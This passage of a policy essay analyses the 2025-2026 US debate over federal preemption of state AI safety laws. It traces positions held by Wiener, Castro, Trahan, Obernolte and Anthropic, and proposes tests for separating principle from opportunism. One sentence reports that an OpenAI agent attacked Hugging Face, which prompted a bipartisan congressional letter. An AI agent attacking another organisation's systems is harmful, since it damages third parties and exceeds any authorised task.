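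Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium from the 2025 budget bill. A year later she had her own draft of a federal AI law, which Morgan Lewis' *Prepping for White House's Proposed AI Framework* describes as a working example of how to turn the administration's aims into statute. The two positions are compatible if she objected only to preemption without federal rules to replace state laws.

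Sacks and another White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, were responsible for preparing the administration's proposal to Congress. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) described the proposal as three pages long, combining very broad preemption with very little federal policy.

### Wiener's view of federal law

Wiener has answered the question of who should set AI safety standards many times. In 2024 he told Semafor, in *California leads in US efforts to rein in AI*, that he hoped California would set a standard for the federal government but had little confidence that Congress would pass a strong law. Later that year, Kohler reported that Wiener would have welcomed federal legislation strong enough to replace his own bill.

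Wiener was a little more guarded a year later. As a guest on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), he accepted that Congress can take over AI regulation and stop states from adding to its rules, and he said that fifty different sets of regulations would not be ideal. He worried about a "watered-down ineffective law" that came with preemption. In February 2026 he said that SB 53 would make a good national standard but should not be the "exclusive approach" (Route Fifty, *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption*, 2026). He now seems to want room for the states even if Congress copies his law, perhaps because he regards it as only a start.

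By May, Scott Wiener was running for Congress. His campaign's *Tech Platform* (2026) calls for a federal AI regulator, minimum safety standards, independent checks, and court orders to halt development at labs that repeatedly and wilfully break the rules. These proposals are much stricter than SB 53. The platform also promises to defend the states' right to govern "when Washington won't", but leaves open what he would do once the federal government acts.

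The podcast's hosts asked Wiener why California should write AI rules with national effects when it objects to other states applying their abortion laws beyond their borders. He first argued from jurisdiction, saying that California's AI laws set conditions for companies that choose to do business there, which is very different from imprisoning a resident of another state. He also said that it is bad to jail people for helping with reproductive health care and good to protect the public from chemical weapons. Only the first answer would still work if he disliked California's law. Many people will agree with the second, but it is a reason to prefer one law to another, and a Texan who opposes abortion could argue the same way.

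### The forum-shopping charge

The Center for Data Innovation's Castro accuses the groups behind state AI bills of "forum-shopping for the friendliest legislature". Castro argues that they don't really believe states know best and go to whichever state will pass the most extreme version of what they want. In this view, preemption would force them to negotiate in Congress.

Some advocates probably do choose states this way. The obvious reply is that companies can shop too, and in early 2025 a company that wanted light rules had good reason to prefer a federal government that was promising to remove burdens on AI. But there is a better version of the charge that doesn't depend on anybody's motives. Suppose each of 50 legislatures has a 5% chance of passing a harmful law, and that any one such law would in practice bind developers everywhere. The chance that at least one state passes it is

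1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

Each legislature may be quite sensible, and the country would still very likely get the bad law. (The 5% is invented, and the calculation assumes that states decide independently, although in fact they copy each other.)

The same arithmetic applies to good laws. If each legislature has a 5% chance of passing a badly needed safety rule, the rule is much more likely to pass somewhere with 50 legislatures than with one. Whether forum-shopping is a problem therefore depends on whether a harmful rule or a missing rule is the bigger danger. People who disagree about the risk of catastrophe will disagree about that too, so this argument about who should decide depends partly on what the rules should be.

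Castro also says that without preemption, advocates have "zero incentive" to compromise in Congress. The events of 2026 count against this. No preemption law passed and state laws were in force, yet safety groups spent June and July negotiating over a federal text. The threat of preemption may have led them to negotiate, and the resulting bill has not passed. But the negotiations seem closer to Hills's theory, in which state laws create the pressure for a federal bargain.

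Castro concedes that a federal standard might turn out stronger than the state ones, and says that Congress should decide anyway because only Congress weighs national security and competition with China. This makes his position testable, because if he means it, he should support preemption even when it comes with federal rules stricter than California's.

### Mythos and the export-control order

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 was evidence about how dangerous frontier models can be, but it had little bearing on which government should respond. Someone who treats the two questions separately should have become more willing to accept strict rules without much changing their view of who should set them.

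The White House partly changed its position after Mythos. According to Bullock, it had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks and dealing with AI mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. It then ordered voluntary testing, led by the National Security Agency, and officials considered compulsory licensing like the Food and Drug Administration's. It continued to want federal control. In early June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) still described the White House as sceptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had not publicly changed his view.

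Trahan changed her position on who should set the standards. She had already strongly supported more oversight of AI, and after Mythos she accepted preemption to get it. Obernolte conceded on what the standards should require by agreeing to federal duties. Bullock calls their draft a compromise "in the truest sense of the phrase, which means that everyone hates it".

On 10 June, Anthropic asked Congress for a rigorous federal law. The export-control order of 12 June then in practice made the company withdraw its Fable 5 model from everyone, not just foreigners. The order gave Anthropic a strong reason to stop favoring federal power.

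The order doesn't seem to have ended Anthropic's support for federal rules. In July the company was still pressing states for tougher laws, as it had before the order, but in November Amodei again asked for federal legislation. This is some evidence that Anthropic's support for federal rules does not depend on how the federal government has just treated it. The evidence is weak because a statute with clear procedures might suit the company better than another sudden order. Bullock complains that the Fable decision gave Anthropic no due process.

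The order took a leading model off the market, which is awkward for an administration that had asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. It shows that federal control does not necessarily mean light regulation.

### How preemption left the main bills

In July, Obernolte and Trahan replaced their June draft with the FRONTIER Act, which tested the positions safety advocates had taken. The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) had attacked the June draft for replacing "a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock had already said that narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would win him over.

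The July bill had both, and he praised it, as did others who had been critical. In a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), who had had concerns about the draft, welcomed the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called the bill "meaningfully better" but said important issues remained.

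These people did what they had led others to expect, which counts in their favour. But the sponsors changed the preemption and the duties at the same time, so the reaction doesn't show which change mattered more. A bill that narrowed the preemption without changing the duties would have been a clearer test.

In August, Caleb Knapp of the Alliance for Secure AI argued for separating the two questions. In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Knapp (2026) wrote that Congress should judge a federal framework by whether it improves oversight of advanced AI, not by whether it settles every question about state and federal authority. This is sensible advice for anyone who thinks the danger is urgent, but it also suits his side, because states keep their authority while the question is unsettled. A supporter of preemption could just as well propose suspending state laws first and arguing about federal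 duties afterwards.

By September, people who disagreed about preempting state laws had come together to call for urgent action. After an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, ten House members, including Trahan, Obernolte and Jacobs, asked House leaders to act immediately. The passages quoted in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) refer to "warning shots before true catastrophes occur" and do not mention preemption. In the Senate, negotiators disagreed about how far the legislation should go, according to Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026).

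Then the Democrats won the midterm elections. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says they will hold both chambers of Congress from January. It predicts that the result could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. As of early December, none of the three main federal bills would override stronger state laws.

Within about six months, Trahan has supported broad preemption, narrower preemption and none, while asking for at least as much oversight each time. The most likely explanation is that she never wanted preemption but was willing to accept it as a concession. The concession helps her less than it did, because a House with a Democratic majority can pass a bill without Republican votes, but it may still help with the Senate filibuster and President Trump's veto. If she offers preemption again to get Republican votes, that would support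 this explanation.

By contrast, Obernolte supported preemption without federal duties in 2025 and preemption with them in 2026. So far he has not joined Trahan in promoting federal duties without preemption. This suggests he cares a good deal about having a single national rule-maker for its own sake.

The election is a weaker test than it looks of whether Democrats support state authority on principle or for partisan advantage. Their bills protect the states, even though a party about to control Congress might be expected to want Congress to have the last word. But a Republican president will run the agencies that enforce any federal law until January 2029, so a purely partisan Democrat would also want to keep state authority. A Democratic presidency would provide a better test. Republicans could face one as early as 2027, if Democrats offer a strict federal law that fully preempts state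 law.

### Telling a consistent view from opportunism

People can change their minds about who should decide without being inconsistent. Gordon and Landa (2020) model a system in which a national government sets a minimum and the states can go beyond it. In that system, the national policy a person prefers depends on what the states could do afterwards.

A simple example shows why views on preemption should depend on the content of the standards. Strictness is measured from 0 to 10, where f is the federal standard and s is the strictest state's standard, which developers in practice follow everywhere. Developers must meet the higher of f and s if the federal standard is a floor, but only f if it is a ceiling. In this example, s is 6, one person thinks the right level is 8, and another thinks it is 3.

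| Federal standard | Result as a floor | Result as a ceiling | Person who wants 8 | Person who wants 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | Prefers a floor | Prefers a ceiling |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | Accepts either | Prefers no federal law |

When the strictness of Congress's standard rises from 4 to 8, the first person stops fighting preemption and the second starts defending the states' authority to set their own rules. Neither has changed their mind about how strict the rules should be, but both would look like hypocrites to anyone who recorded only their views on federalism.

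Someone who backs whichever government will write the better rule is being honest if they give that as their reason. An opportunist would take the same positions but claim that the Constitution or national security requires one particular government to decide, then drop that principle once that government becomes inconvenient.

Three kinds of observation help to tell them apart. One is whether somebody stated their condition in advance, as Bullock did. AVERI's condition, that state laws should stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, is easy to check. It is harder to hold Anthropic to its demand for a "rigorous" law, because the word could describe almost any law the company ends up supporting.

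Another test is whether someone defends their preferred rule-maker even when doing so goes against their own interests. Lummis may be an example. She wants a federal standard that lets AI develop to its full extent in civilian use, but she would let states go further, and cites Tennessee's law protecting singers' voices. Castro or OpenAI would do the equivalent by supporting a strict federal licensing law because it was federal, and Wiener would do it by accepting preemption under a strong federal law that left California nothing to add.

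The last question is whether the principle holds on other subjects. Wiener's holds reasonably well. He wrote California's net neutrality law after the federal government withdrew its own protections, and he also wants Congress to pass one. His answer about abortion shows how hard it is to apply the principle consistently to a policy he opposes.

An argument may be right even when the person making it fails all these tests. OpenAI's wish for lighter rules has no bearing on whether federal agencies have more expertise in biological weapons than California does. Similarly, if an activist picked Illinois because its legislature was friendly, that doesn't affect whether the audits required by the law find dangerous models.

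Motives matter more when we have to take somebody's word for a fact. Anyone can check whether two state laws have conflicting reporting deadlines, but only the company knows what it spends on complying with both. A company that wants preemption has a reason to give a high figure, and an advocate who wants to keep the state laws has a reason to assume a low one. Interested parties also choose which facts to mention. Castro writes about advocates who look for the legislature most likely to side with them but leaves out companies that do the same, while Wiener's platform attacks the moratorium and doesn't discuss preemption by a strong federal law.
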